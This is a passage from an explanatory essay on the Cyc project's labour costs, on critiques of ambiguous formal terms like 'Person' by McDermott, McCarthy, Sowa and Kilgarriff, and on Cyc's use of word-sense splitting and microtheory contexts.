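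Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring because one good axiom can replace a million poor ones. A team that was improving might even have reduced the total. But the number is the main measure of progress that the project published.

### The arithmetic of labour

The team estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes to work out, write and test. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year could write 1,500 rules in a year. A million rules would take about 670 person-years, and 30 million would take about 20,000.

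The table gives the reported figures. The last column but one divides the labour by the number of assertions, at 2,000 hours a year.

| Year | Assertions | Person-years | Money | Minutes per assertion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 (plan) | 30,000 articles | 150 | – | – | Lenat |
| 1989 | 1 million | – | – | – | Liu |
| 1995 | about 1 million | 100 | – | 12 | Lenat |
| 2001 | 1.4 million | 500 | $50 million | 43 | Hiltzik (2001), in *Birth of a Thinking Machine* |
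| 2006 | 2.2 million | 900 | – | 49 | Matuszek and colleagues |
| 2009 | 4 million | – | – | – | Witbrock |
| 2023 | about 30 million | 2,000 | about $200 million | 8 | Lenat and Marcus; Liu for assertions and money |

The 1995 labour figure looks low. A hundred person-years over eleven years averages nine people, but Lenat mentions dozens of people entering knowledge, so he may have counted only part of the work. The 2001 and 2006 figures are closer to the 80-minute estimate, but they still allow enough time for only about half of the assertions to be rules that took that long.

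By 2023 the gap was much wider. At 80 minutes a rule, people could have written 3 million rules in 2,000 person-years, a tenth of the total. The real number must be lower, because the team included programmers as well as logicians. Between 2006 and 2023 the knowledge base grew by roughly 28 million assertions for 1,100 person-years of work, or less than five minutes each. Nobody could complete all the steps from the wet horse example to a tested axiom in that time.

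Yet Lenat and Marcus describe nearly all the assertions as general rules of thumb, written by hand. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) refers to tens of millions of rules. These descriptions are consistent with the labour figures if "rule" includes very short statements, such as `(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)`, which means that every dog is a mammal. This rule is general because it covers all dogs, but anyone can type it in a few seconds, and it contributes much less than an axiom about what makes people happy.

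In 2006 Cyc had 2.2 million assertions about 250,000 terms, or fewer than nine per term. Matuszek and colleagues' sample entry for `Event` already has seven: an English comment, two assertions about what sort of category it is, two that help manage the vocabulary, one that places it in the hierarchy and one that separates it from another category. None of them describes how events behave. Hayes had wanted many axioms for each concept. On these figures, the typical term in Cyc had few or none of the kind he had in mind, although the most important terms no doubt had many.

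The cost is harder to establish. Cycorp's website puts research spending in the first decade alone at $100 million, while Hiltzik, a reporter for the *Los Angeles Times*, gives $50 million for the first 17 years. The lower figure fits the labour better, since it works out at $100,000 per person-year, as does the later total of $200 million.

Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010, and the computer scientist Heiko Paulheim arrived at a similar figure in 2018. Liu's estimate for the years after 2015 is $0.70. These figures don't closely match the table, where the totals come to about $36 per assertion in 2001 and $7 by 2023, but both sets show a large drop in the later years.

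Liu suggests that the drop in cost occurred because most of the new assertions after 2015 probably came from commercial projects, and it is easier to formalise a company's written rules than to work out what everyone knows about fruit and vegetables. If the drop had occurred because Lenat's knowledge pump was working, the cost should also have been falling during the 1990s and early 2000s, when the team was writing common sense, but the table shows no such fall.

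Cyc's vocabulary did not level off either. The 1985 guess about how quickly new entries would become rare implied a total of roughly 50,000 terms. Cyc had that many by 1989, about 100,000 by 1995 and about 250,000 by 2006.

Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc would need kept rising. In 1986 Lenat expected to need at least 250,000 rules. Around 1990 the team settled on a million concepts for the finished system, after several methods gave similar totals. Alan Kay, for example, multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. Marvin Minsky assumed that people learn four concepts an hour during 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21, although 200,000 is about the total number of hours in 21 years, including sleep. In 1991 Lenat hoped that Cyc would have 10 million facts in 1994 or 1995 and would then begin to learn mainly by reading. By 2001 he thought it would take 100 million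 assertions to match what a typical person knows. At 80 minutes each, writing them would take about 67,000 person-years.

### Why more people did not help

The project tried to overcome its shortage of labour by hiring more people, and according to Hiltzik, the teams of programmers sometimes exceeded 100. But Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell, not just output per person. They blame a lack of coherence and longer chains of reporting.

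By 2001 Cycorp had 65 staff, about 20 of them philosophers. One was Charles Klein, a metaphysician who had answered an advertisement for "ontological engineers" in *Jobs for Philosophers*. He spent his days typing in assertions about subjects such as belief and answering the program's requests for clarification. This work was very different from the copying and editing that the 1985 plan had assigned to lightly trained staff.

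These specialists all had to use thousands of terms in the same way. A former member of the project recalled that when a group of botanists couldn't agree on how to represent something, they would take the question to Lenat, who would think for a while, perhaps draw some diagrams on a whiteboard, and give them the answer. Among 50 people there are 1,225 pairs who might understand a term differently, and among 100 there are 4,950, so adding specialists could create many more disagreements for Lenat to settle.

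Large software projects also slow down when managers add people, so the result alone is not evidence that the meanings of words were the problem. But it does rule out adding people as the simplest way to finish the job. A team of 50 would need 400 years to write 30 million rules at 80 minutes each, and by Cycorp's own account a team of 100 might have taken longer.

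## 1976 to 1993: the argument that a term such as "person" has no single logical meaning

Critics of logical AI gave reasons to think that many of the disagreements Lenat settled at his whiteboard had no correct answer, because the formal terms came from English words and most English words have more than one meaning. The critics made their points separately, and often about other programs. Put together, their argument runs like this:

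1. People who build a knowledge base name its formal terms after English words.
2. They decide what to write about a term by asking themselves what is true of the things the word applies to.
3. Most of the words have several senses, and a rule that is true in one sense is often false in another.
4. So different axioms about the same term often rely on different senses.
5. An interpretation gives each term only one set of objects.
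6. So either no interpretation makes all the axioms true, or the only ones that do are interpretations nobody intended.

Steps 1 and 2 describe Cyc's working methods fairly, and step 5 is part of the definition of an interpretation. Most of the dispute concerns step 4. One careful writer can keep a single sense of "person" in mind for an afternoon, but it is much less obvious that dozens of writers can keep to the same sense for decades.

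### A company with a mother

Here is an invented example. Suppose a biologist and a lawyer both write axioms for a knowledge base that has one formal term, `Person`. The biologist writes that every person has a biological mother, and that whatever has a biological mother is an animal:

`∀x (Person(x) ⇒ ∃y biologicalMother(x, y))`

`∀x ∀y (biologicalMother(x, y) ⇒ Animal(x))`

The lawyer writes that every corporation is a person:

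`∀x (Corporation(x) ⇒ Person(x))`

She is right too. The US Dictionary Act, for example, tells courts to read "person" in a federal statute as including corporations, unless the context indicates otherwise. Someone else adds that no corporation is an animal, and a clerk enters a company called Acme:

`∀x (Corporation(x) ⇒ ¬Animal(x))`

`Corporation(Acme)`

The engine can now reason as follows:

1. Acme is a corporation and every corporation is a person, so `Person(Acme)`.
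2. Every person has a biological mother, so there is some y for which `biologicalMother(Acme, y)`.
3. Whatever has a biological mother is an animal, so `Animal(Acme)`.
4. Acme is a corporation and no corporation is an animal, so `¬Animal(Acme)`.

This contradiction does far more damage than one false statement would, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. Let Q be any sentence, such as "the moon is made of bronze", and write ∨ for "or". The engine can derive `Animal(Acme) ∨ Q` from `Animal(Acme)`, since an "or" statement is true whenever at least one of its halves is. But it has also derived `¬Animal(Acme)`, which rules out the first half and leaves Q. The same steps can also prove that the moon is not made of bronze.

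The definition of "follows from" gives the same result. If no interpretation makes all the axioms true, none can make them true and a conclusion false, so every conclusion follows.

The four general axioms can all be true together as long as the domain contains no corporation. A program that looked only for contradictions among the rules would therefore find nothing wrong when the lawyer added hers. The contradiction would appear only when the clerk entered Acme, and nobody would think to question that entry.

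Because most of Cyc's rules are defaults, it would not prove that the moon is made of bronze. It would have arguments both for and against Acme being an animal, and would have to choose between them. Someone could help by recording that corporations are an exception to the rule about mothers. But corporations are also exceptions to the rules that people sleep, have blood and eventually die, so each of those rules would need the same repair.

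The error is harder to notice if nobody writes that corporations are not animals. The remaining axioms are consistent, and the engine infers that Acme is an animal. If the knowledge base also contains the default that animals have heads, the engine infers that Acme has a head. No contradiction reveals the error, because the axioms describe a possible world, though not the one the biologist or the lawyer had in mind.

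### Human beings and legal persons

Replacing `Person` with two terms, `HumanBeing` and `LegalPerson`, removes the contradiction. Human beings have biological mothers and corporations are legal persons, so the engine can no longer derive that Acme has a mother.

Someone then has to decide where every other rule about persons belongs. "People sleep" goes with `HumanBeing`, and "people can own property" goes with `LegalPerson`. "People can break their promises" seems to need both. A rule that every human being is a legal person would let human beings inherit the rules about property, but it would have to specify the times and places where it holds, because many past laws did not treat enslaved people as legal persons.

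Two terms may not be enough either. Philosophers have used "person" as an example of a difficult word for centuries. In the 1694 edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke distinguished a person from a "man", by which he meant a living human body. He defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times, and he called the word a forensic term because it concerns who is responsible for what. He retold a story about a parrot that could hold a rational conversation, and remarked that people would take it for a very clever parrot and not for a man. In Locke's sense, such a parrot might be a person, while a newborn baby is human but arguably not yet a person, and Acme is not a person.

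Splitting a term also does not remove vagueness, because `HumanBeing` has unclear cases of its own, such as embryos. If an embryo is a human being from conception and divides into identical twins about a week later, perhaps one human being has become two, or has ceased to exist without dying. If human beings begin at birth, a baby that kicks its mother the day before is not a human being. A boundary somewhere in between avoids both results, but a classical interpretation needs an exact boundary, and English speakers do not agree on a particular second of a pregnancy at which the word begins to apply.

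Brain-dead patients raise a similar difficulty at the other end of life. A ventilator keeps them breathing, their hearts beat and their wounds can heal, but they have permanently lost all brain function. In 2013 doctors in California declared a girl, Jahi McMath, brain-dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law accommodates religious objections to brain death, and doctors there treated her as a living patient until 2018. A knowledge base can record both legal positions by labelling one "California" and the other "New Jersey", but the labels don't determine whether she belonged in the set `HumanBeing` during those years, and so whether the engine should apply its rules about living people to her.

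Whether "people" includes the dead depends on the sentence. "How many people are in the churchyard?" is normally a question about visitors, but "How many people are buried in the churchyard?" can only be about the dead. English speakers switch between the two ways of counting without noticing, but an ontologist has to decide whether `HumanBeing` includes Napoleon. Everyone who then writes a default such as "human beings need food" has to remember that decision.

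Some later readers of Cyc's record thought this was its main problem. David Gunning, who managed research programmes at DARPA, the US military's research agency, gives several reasons in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) why Cyc never became a generally useful source of common sense. He puts the brittleness of symbolic logic first. He writes that its black-or-white symbols "never quite match the subtleties of the human concepts" they stand for, and that questions in English never quite match the symbols either. He gives no measurements to support this, and Cyc had enough other difficulties that his ranking is a matter of judgement.

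### Sixty-four readings of one rule

Another cost comes from the number of ways to read a rule. Lenat and Marcus's axiom that people love their children has three terms that matter, `Person`, `parent` and `loves`. Suppose each has four senses. "Person" could mean a human being, a legal person, a thinking being in Locke's sense, or a grammatical person, as in "first person singular". A parent could be someone's parent by birth, an adoptive parent, anyone who brings up a child, or a parent company. "Love" could mean affection, romantic love, keen enjoyment (as of pizza), or the goodwill that some religions ask people to feel towards everyone. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 readings, of which these are four:

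| `Person` | `parent` | `loves` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| human being | parent by birth | feels affection for | usually true |
| human being | adoptive parent | feels affection for | usually true |
| human being | parent by birth | is in love with | false |
| legal person | parent company | feels affection for | false |

The number 64 overstates the work of writing the rule. The writer knows what she means, so she makes three choices, each from four options, and never considers the other combinations. The number is a fairer measure of the work for a person or program that has to interpret the rule later without knowing what she meant.

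Restrictions on which words can combine rule out many of the readings. Allen (1991), in *Natural Language, Knowledge Representation, and Logical Form*, gives the example "The pilot ate his lunch". A pilot can be a small flame, a preliminary study or someone who flies aeroplanes, but only an animate thing can eat, so the first two senses are ruled out. Similarly, a rule that only animals feel affection excludes the reading in which a parent company is loving.

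But such restrictions cannot separate parents by birth from adoptive parents, just as they could not separate mothers from sisters, and the difference affects which conclusions can be drawn. An anonymous sperm donor is a parent by birth but may have no feelings about the child. An axiom about inherited eye colour is true of him but not of the man who brought the child up.

Allen was writing about programs that read English, which usually listed the possible readings of a sentence and used the knowledge base to pick one. He reported that this was hard to manage in practice, even after the builders had chosen applications that avoided most ambiguity, so the programs had to guess a single reading before they started to reason. He proposed designing formal languages that could represent an ambiguous statement without resolving it, and settling the sense later if the reasoning required it. Cyc's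 founders had instead wanted to remove ambiguity before anything was entered.

If a term that mixes several meanings gets into the knowledge base, the work of removing it grows with the number of axioms that use it. Suppose `Person` occurs in 10,000 axioms. At five minutes each, deciding which new term each axiom needs would take about 830 hours, or five months of one person's work, and the next split would require another review of this kind.

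### Gravity drowns

The best-known mishap of this kind came from a much smaller program. In the mid-1970s James Meehan, a doctoral student at Yale, wrote Tale-Spin, which made up simple stories by working out what its characters would do. In one story Henry Ant slips and falls into a river while his friend Bill Bird sits on the bank, and the program next wrote that gravity drowned.

Meehan had encoded Henry's fall as gravity moving Henry into the river, using the same term as for a character who carries something from one place to another. The program had a rule that anyone who carries an object to a place ends up there too, so it put gravity in the river along with Henry. In the program, anyone in a river drowned unless they could get out or had a friend to rescue them. Henry had his friend Bill, but gravity drowned because it had no legs, wings or friends.

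The trouble in this story came from `PTRANS`, the formal term for moving, and not from the English word "fell", which is unambiguous here. `PTRANS` covered both carrying a thing and merely causing it to move, but the rule about ending up in the same place was true only of carrying. The computer scientist Drew McDermott discussed the same term soon afterwards in *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!* (1978). He noted that whatever does the moving should be an animate agent, and that a precise notation must either forbid anything else or state what it would mean.

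That restriction would have fixed the error about gravity. It would not fix the case of a boy who throws a ball into the river, if the programmer encoded the throw in the same way. Boys are animate, so the same rule would put him in the river too. To fix that case, somebody has to notice that the term has two senses and split it into two terms.

McDermott gives another example of a term that its users understood in two ways. A reasoning system called AMORD marked its goals with the symbol `SHOW`, so that `(SHOW p)` apparently meant that the system was interested in whether p was true. He imagines an insurance company adding a rule that cancels John Doe's policy if anyone takes an interest in his health. Later someone asks the system whose health is bad. The question has a variable in place of a name, which matches "John Doe", so the system cancels his policy even though the person asking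 had never heard of him.

McDermott did not think this made AMORD worthless. But he thought that only the users' own caution about pushing `SHOW` too far protected them from nonsense, and they had no way to know how far was too far.

### What is in a name

In 1976 McDermott wrote a widely quoted attack on the naming of formal terms, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as `UNDERSTAND` or `GOAL` and then assumed the code did what the names described. He called such names wishful mnemonics and wrote that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself." *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) reprints the passage and extends the criticism to tests of AI systems, which researchers often name after the general ability they hope to measure.

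McDermott also suggested replacing a key name in a program with a meaningless one to see whether the programmer still admires the result, a check that the essay *Truly Part of You* retells. Some programs recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbols `HAPPINESS` and `STATE-OF-MIND`. Replacing the second symbol gives `IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)`, which he wrote "looks much more dubious."

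Renaming terms in this way shows how much of the apparent knowledge comes from the reader. It cannot test whether the logic works, because an engine's deductions stay the same, as with `loves` and `R17`. By this standard, a term like `Person` with hundreds of axioms does far better than a bare link between two symbols. But renaming also shows how much the people who write axioms depend on the names. If Cycorp had renamed `#$Person` to `#$G1073`, an ontologist could still have worked out a good deal about it from the existing axioms, but she would have had to read them first. With the English name, she can write the next axiom immediately from what she knows about people. This is step 2 of the argument, and most of the ambiguity enters this way.

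McCarthy gave the standard reply in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He wrote that English words are suitable as mnemonics for technical terms, and that it does no harm if a term lacks some of the word's connotations. He added the condition that nobody may "sneak the extra connotations back in later" without changing the axioms to match. He had given Bar-Hillel much the same answer about `at` in 1958.

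This is logically correct, and it refutes any argument that a formal term must be ambiguous simply because its name is. The lawyer who entered corporations as persons broke McCarthy's condition, but it is hard to see how she could have known. The biologist's axioms were true of the people she knew, her own axiom was true in law, and she saw nothing on the screen to indicate that `Person` had a technical sense that excluded companies. To meet McCarthy's condition, each writer must know everything that the existing axioms imply about a term, which is reasonable to expect of a researcher with a page of axioms but much less so of a team with a million.

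The axioms also cannot fully fix a term's meaning, because they always leave other interpretations open. The English comment attached to a term narrows the meaning further, provided that every writer reads it and understands it the same way. The reply is still right that people can, with effort, keep a formal term to one sense.

McDermott had once sided with McCarthy, and in 1978 he defended the demand that every symbol stand for something definite. He advised designers to ask, before adding a term or rule, whether the term denotes anything they can specify and whether the rule is true. He granted that this kind of semantics might never work for English "in all its glory", but thought this was no objection to using it for a program's internal notation.

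His reason was that he wanted programs to be additive, meaning that experts could keep adding correct rules without making the old ones incorrect. The Acme example lacks this property. When the lawyer added a correct rule, the biologist's correct rules stopped working, because each rule was correct only in its own writer's sense of "person". McDermott's early work therefore gives the best statement of the standard Cyc needed to meet, and explains well why ambiguous terms prevent a knowledge base from meeting it.

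By 1987 he had lost confidence in the larger project of writing down in logic what people know before working out how programs would use it. His "Critique of Pure Reason" attacked the project because it makes sense only if a large part of thinking is deduction, which he had come to doubt. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there, for instance, is guessing at a cause that she can't deduce from what she knows.

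McCarthy agreed that this takes more than deduction, but insisted that deduction was essential. He conceded that nobody had succeeded in writing down what people know separately from how they use it, because nobody yet had a general enough formalism, and that even toy examples raised serious unsolved problems. He challenged the critics to find a method that was a lot better and was not "just logic in disguise."

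Others thought McDermott had been too gentle. In *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987), Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and begs someone to find a flaw in the reasoning. They did not want to abandon logic entirely, though, and wrote that people can go on giving presents without Santa. McDermott's 1978 paper had dismissed KRL, a notation that Bobrow helped to design, as a castle in the air.

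In 1991 the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made the criticism that bore most directly on Cyc's vocabulary. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, one of the builders of Dendral, had just published "On the Thresholds of Knowledge", a long defence of the Cyc approach. Smith's reply, "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia", argued that the meaning of a representation depends on the circumstances in which someone uses it and on their purpose. If so, choosing better terms would not be enough to fix the meaning of `Person`, because a tax clerk and a ward nurse use the word for different purposes and so mean different things by it.

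Two years later the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a set of reviews of *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*, the book on Cyc by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha. The reviewers included Elkan and Greiner (1993) and John Sowa, who had worked on knowledge representation at IBM. Sowa called what people have in their heads "knowledge soup", because it is fluid and lumpy and its parts don't always agree. One of his examples is the term "oil well". Defining it as a hole in the ground that produces oil leaves unclear whether dry holes and capped holes count, and when three holes feed a single pipe, people may count one well or three. Sowa still saw a use for logic. He thought that people make many small, precise theories out of the soup for particular purposes, and that it is a mistake to expect one theory to cover all of it.

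### Whether words have separate senses

All this assumes that "person" has a definite number of senses, which an ontologist could, with enough work, list and give separate terms. Several professional lexicographers doubted even that. Hanks raises the question in *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, after more than 30 years of writing and editing definitions. *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff 2008, first published in 1997) takes its title from a remark by the lexicographer Sue Atkins.

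Linguists have tests for whether a word is ambiguous. In "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes", both women may have brought a fish, or both a medieval weapon, but not one of each, so "pike" is ambiguous. In "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick", one may have raised his left hand and the other his right, so "hand" has a single meaning that covers both.

Kilgarriff objects that the test works well on words everyone already agrees about but gives little help with the others. His example is "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry", where Ellen may have bought seedlings and Harry may have bought food for dinner. Different speakers can give different answers, and the same speaker can change her mind when the sentence changes. Answers also vary for "person". "Mary is a person and so is Acme" sounds like a joke to most people, but a company lawyer could say it seriously.

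Kilgarriff argues that dictionaries list separate senses largely because buyers want a book that settles arguments. Lexicographers decide every day whether to lump two uses together or split them, and often the opposite decision would have been just as good. In a typical modern project, the lexicographer calls up every example of a word in a large collection of texts, groups the examples that seem to belong together, and only then tries to say what each group has in common. How finely to sort them depends on who the dictionary is for, and Kilgarriff concludes that senses exist only relative to some purpose.

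He probably goes too far for words like "bank", since no dictionary would put riversides and lenders in the same group. For closer senses, though, the evidence on human agreement supports him. Researchers have measured agreement by asking people to label words in ordinary text with senses from WordNet, a large database of English words built at Princeton. In "A Case Study on Inter-Annotator Agreement for Word Sense Disambiguation" (1999), Hwee Tou Ng, Chung Yong Lim and Shou King Foo compared the labels that two groups had independently given to the same 30,000 or so examples. The groups agreed 57% of the time. Benjamin Snyder and Martha Palmer reported 72.5% agreement on running text in "The English All-Words Task" (2004).

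Annotators agree more often when word senses are broader. For *OntoNotes* (2006), Eduard Hovy and colleagues merged and clarified the senses of a word until their annotators agreed on about 90% of a sample. But two uses that share a broad label may still need different axioms.

If writers agreed independently on each of a rule's three terms 72.5% of the time, they would agree on the whole rule 38% of the time. At 90% per term, they would agree on the whole rule 73% of the time. These figures don't apply directly to Cyc, because its ontologists were trained, could read the comments and could ask each other, whereas the annotators had to choose from someone else's list. Many of the disagreements were also between senses so close that most rules would be true in both. Still, the studies make it hard to defend the Cyc team's 1985 assumption that introspection usually settles what a word means.

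### Good enough for the purpose

A defender of Cyc can accept nearly all of this and reply that approximate terms are good enough. McDermott pointed out in 1978 that physicists get useful results from the ideal gas, which does not exist. A payroll program can define "person" as "living adult with a bank account" and run for years before a case such as an embryo or a talking parrot comes up. Most uses of most words are also ordinary. Kilgarriff looked at all 715 examples of "handbag" and its variants in a 100-million-word collection of British English and found that only a couple of dozen, or about 3%, fit the dictionary definition poorly or not at all. Several of these came from journalists writing about Margaret Thatcher hitting people with her handbag.

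This reply is right about payroll programs, and it explains why some expert systems worked well with very crude vocabularies. Their builders had one task in mind, and that task determined the relevant sense of each word. The reply is less convincing for Cyc, which was meant to serve every purpose, including ones nobody had thought of yet. If Kilgarriff is right that senses depend on purposes, an ontologist writing a general-purpose axiom has no basis for deciding how finely to divide "person".

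Small mismatches in meaning also add up over a long argument, as exceptions to default rules do. If a term shared by two axioms has the same meaning in both 98% of the time, an argument with 20 such links will be free of mismatches about two-thirds of the time. Short arguments would nearly always avoid them, which may be why a system can look much better in a demonstration than in daily use.

McCarthy accepted that formal theories idealise, but he thought somebody still had to explain how a reasoner decides which idealisation to use. In his example, a person drops a barometer off a building and times its fall. The formula s = ½gt², where s is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time, gives the height of the building. But the person needs common sense to choose that formula and to see that the time on the watch is the t in it. Similarly with words, an approximate term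 is useful to someone who can tell when the approximation has stopped working, and this ability was part of the common sense that Cyc was supposed to acquire.

### How people manage

People also reason with ambiguous words constantly, usually without harm. This is the best evidence that ambiguity alone cannot rule out intelligence, so anyone arguing against Cyc has to explain what people do differently.

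Psychologists have studied how people understand ambiguous words by timing how quickly they recognise related ones. Someone who has just heard "doctor" recognises "nurse" on a screen faster than an unrelated word. After hearing "bank" on its own, people are quicker to recognise both "river" and "money". If "bank" is in a sentence where only one sense fits, the advantage for the word related to the other sense disappears 50 to 200 milliseconds later. So people seem to call up several senses each time they hear the word, then drop the ones that don't fit.

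The senses of a word are not always as separate as those of "bank". Kilgarriff describes a 1992 experiment by the psychologist John Williams on words such as "firm", which can mean solid or strict. In a sentence about strictness, "firm" still helped people recognise the word "solid", but in a sentence about a solid object it did not help them recognise "strict". The central sense, here "solid", apparently stays active while people are using the other one. Williams warned that the results varied a lot between people and between words, so this evidence is suggestive at best. If the finding holds up, people don't have a separate mental term for each sense, which is what Cyc's designers wanted Cyc to have.

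Step 3 of the argument is therefore true of both people and knowledge bases, but step 5 is true only of knowledge bases. A listener can give "person" one meaning in a courtroom and another in a maternity ward, and she can ask if she can't tell which the speaker means. A knowledge base may combine an assertion with one that a stranger wrote 15 years earlier for another purpose, and by then neither writer may be around to explain what they meant.

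## 1989 to 2010: splitting senses and adding contexts

Cyc's builders agreed that English words have many senses, but they thought they could keep this ambiguity out of CycL. From the start, ontologists created a separate formal term for each sense of a word. In 1989 the team added contexts, so that ontologists could put a statement that was true only in some circumstances into a context that stood for those circumstances.

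### One term for each meaning

Cycorp's *Glossary* compares Cyc's assertions to English sentences, except that each assertion "has one intended meaning, and makes its context explicit". On this view, ambiguity belongs to English strings, which Cyc handles in its lexicon, a set of assertions that link formal terms to words. One assertion records that English speakers can refer to `#$Guitar-Electric` as an "electric guitar".

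The same word can have links to several terms. Cycorp released the most general part of its vocabulary in the late 1990s, and its *Upper CYC Ontology flat file* has both `#$Pound-UnitOfMass` and `#$Pound-UnitOfForce`. A suffix in the term's name often marks the sense. `#$Director-Movie` does not cover company directors, and `#$Resident-Medical` means a hospital doctor, not an inhabitant. An ontologist chooses the sense when she types the term, but a program that reads English has to work out which term the writer meant.

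Cyc also gives each item in the knowledge base a 128-bit number that never changes and is the same in every copy of the system. This guarantees that two ontologists are using the same symbol, but they have to rely on the existing assertions and the English comment for evidence that they mean the same thing by it.

Some of the comments are very precise. `#$PortableObject` covers things that are not fastened down and that their usual users can easily move. According to the comment, a cat counts because its owner can pick it up, but a car doesn't because it does the transporting itself, even though the driver controls it. Beds barely count, since most people have to slide them or take them apart to move them. Similarly, filling out a charity's pledge card is not an instance of `#$Paying`, because it doesn't transfer any rights to money.

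These rulings help someone with a similar case only if she can see the reasoning behind them. In 1998 Stuart Aitken extended a public ontology based largely on Cyc's upper vocabulary. His paper that year, *Extending the HPKB-Upper-Level Ontology*, argued that other people can reuse such an ontology only if its designers document why they made their choices. The comment about cats and cars documents the reasoning fairly well, but the one on `#$PhoneNumber` only defines a phone number as a string that represents a telephone number.

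### The entry for `#$Person`

In its comment on `#$Person`, Cycorp defined the term as the collection of all human beings, noted that it "excludes non-human legal persons", and referred readers to `#$Agent` for those. Cycorp had therefore foreseen that someone might enter a corporation as a person, and a lawyer who read the comment would have put Acme in a different collection.

Neighbouring terms cover some other senses of "person". Every person is a `#$LegalAgent`, a broader category that ontologists can also use for companies. `#$PerceptualAgent` is the collection of all sentient agents. It would include Locke's talking parrot, which would not be a `#$Person`, but it would not distinguish that parrot from any other. The comment identifies persons with the species *Homo sapiens* but leaves open whether embryos are human beings.

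The entry also makes every person a primate and an omnivore, presumably in the biologist's sense of a species that can eat both plants and animals. In everyday English, a vegetarian is not an omnivore. If another ontologist adds that sensible-looking rule, the engine can conclude that no vegetarian is a person. The definition of `#$Person` removes one ambiguity, but it relies on other terms whose English names can also be ambiguous.

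OpenCyc's `HumanAdult` raises a similar problem. ConceptNet, another knowledge base, has an entry for *human adult* that links to OpenCyc's term. The entry classes human adults as a kind of "sexually mature thing", and foreign ministers, aviators and beekeepers as kinds of human adult. A 15-year-old beekeeper may well be an adult in the biological sense, but if somebody else then writes that human adults can vote, the engine will infer that she can vote.

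SUMO, another public ontology, divided "person" differently. It has one term for humans and another, `CognitiveAgent`, for sentient agents that can reason and have responsibilities. SUMO's *CognitiveAgent* calls this essentially the legal or ethical notion of a person, and suggests that gorillas, dolphins and extraterrestrials might qualify. Companies don't qualify because they aren't sentient, although they are the standard example of non-human legal persons. SUMO also has an axiom that whatever learns is a cognitive agent, so a rat that learns its way through a maze counts as a person in the legal or ethical sense.

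Ontologists sometimes choose not to split a word. According to its comment, the term `#$Portugal` includes both the physical and the political aspects of the country. This is convenient because most people who mention Portugal don't decide whether they mean the land or the state. But anyone who writes a rule about countries has to check that it works for something that is both land with beaches and a state with debts.

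### True in a context

Separate terms don't help when a statement is true in some circumstances and false in others. Lenat (1998) recalls in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* that by 1989, when Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, the team was finding it hard to fit them all into a single "flat" world. His colleague R. V. Guha did most of the work on a solution, set out in his Stanford thesis, "Contexts: A Formalization and Some Applications" (1991). McCarthy was developing similar ideas at the time.

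Their central device is an operator called `ist`, for "is true". `ist(c, p)` means that the statement p is true in the context c. The father's two answers about vampires then become

`ist(DraculaStories, ∃x Vampire(x))`

`ist(RealWorld, ¬∃x Vampire(x))`

These don't contradict each other, because neither is an outright claim about whether vampires exist. Contexts are also objects in the logic, so general rules can refer to them.

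McCarthy wanted contexts partly because they make axioms shorter. In a draft for the Cyc team, *Notes on contexts (for CYC)* (1990), he uses the relation "above" between toy blocks as an example. This relation is transitive, like `at` in his airport example. People move blocks around, so without contexts every axiom about "above" needs an extra variable s for the situation.

His "Notes on Formalizing Context" (1993) shows how to do this. One context, the theory of "above", has rules that don't mention situations, such as

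`∀x ∀y (on(x, y) ⇒ above(x, y))`

There is also a context c(s) for each situation s, and every c(s) imports the rules of the theory. A further rule, called a lifting rule because it carries statements from one context to another, connects the short form to the long one:

`∀x ∀y ∀s (on(x, y, s) ⇔ ist(c(s), on(x, y)))`

A second lifting rule does the same for `above`. Now suppose that block A is on block B in situation S0:

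1. `on(A, B, S0)` is given.
2. By the lifting rule, `ist(c(S0), on(A, B))`.
3. The imported rule applies inside that context, so `ist(c(S0), above(A, B))`.
4. By the lifting rule for `above`, `above(A, B, S0)`.

The reasoning takes more steps than it would if every rule included a situation, but the person writing the theory of "above" never has to think about time.

Cyc's contexts are called microtheories, and each assertion belongs to exactly one. In the design of 1989 to 1991, a microtheory consisted of assertions and the assumptions they shared. For example, Panton and colleagues describe a microtheory for normal physical conditions, which contains the assertion that fluorine is a gas. Its shared assumptions include the temperatures and pressures found at the Earth's surface, so nobody has to repeat them for each substance.

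A microtheory can inherit from a more general one through a relation called `genlMt`. In effect, Cyc follows the rule

`(genlMt(c1, c2) ∧ ist(c2, p)) ⇒ ist(c1, p)`

so that whatever is true in the general context c2 is also true in the specialised context c1. This is itself only a default. A microtheory about baseball inherits what is true of sporting events in general, unless it contains something to the contrary. At the top is BaseKB, which every other microtheory inherits from, and which should therefore contain very little.

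Assertions in the same microtheory are supposed to be consistent with each other, but two microtheories can disagree. Panton and colleagues thought it impossible to keep millions of assertions consistent all at once. Even consistency within each microtheory was hard to achieve. When critics complained that OpenCyc was formally inconsistent, Matuszek and colleagues did not deny it, and replied that inconsistency is difficult to overcome in a large knowledge base built mostly by hand.

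### One term in two contexts

Microtheories make it somewhat harder to keep to the policy of one meaning per term. For example, ontologists can classify `#$Philosopher` differently in two microtheories. Cyc's upper vocabulary distinguishes occupations from categories based on something people do regularly, such as `#$Tourist`. Its comments recommend the occupation category for anything a person can do as a job, which includes philosophy. But Spinoza ground lenses for a living, and a microtheory about the history of ideas should still include him as a philosopher. If one microtheory counts only people with philosophy jobs and the other counts Spinoza, `#$Philosopher` refers to different people in each.

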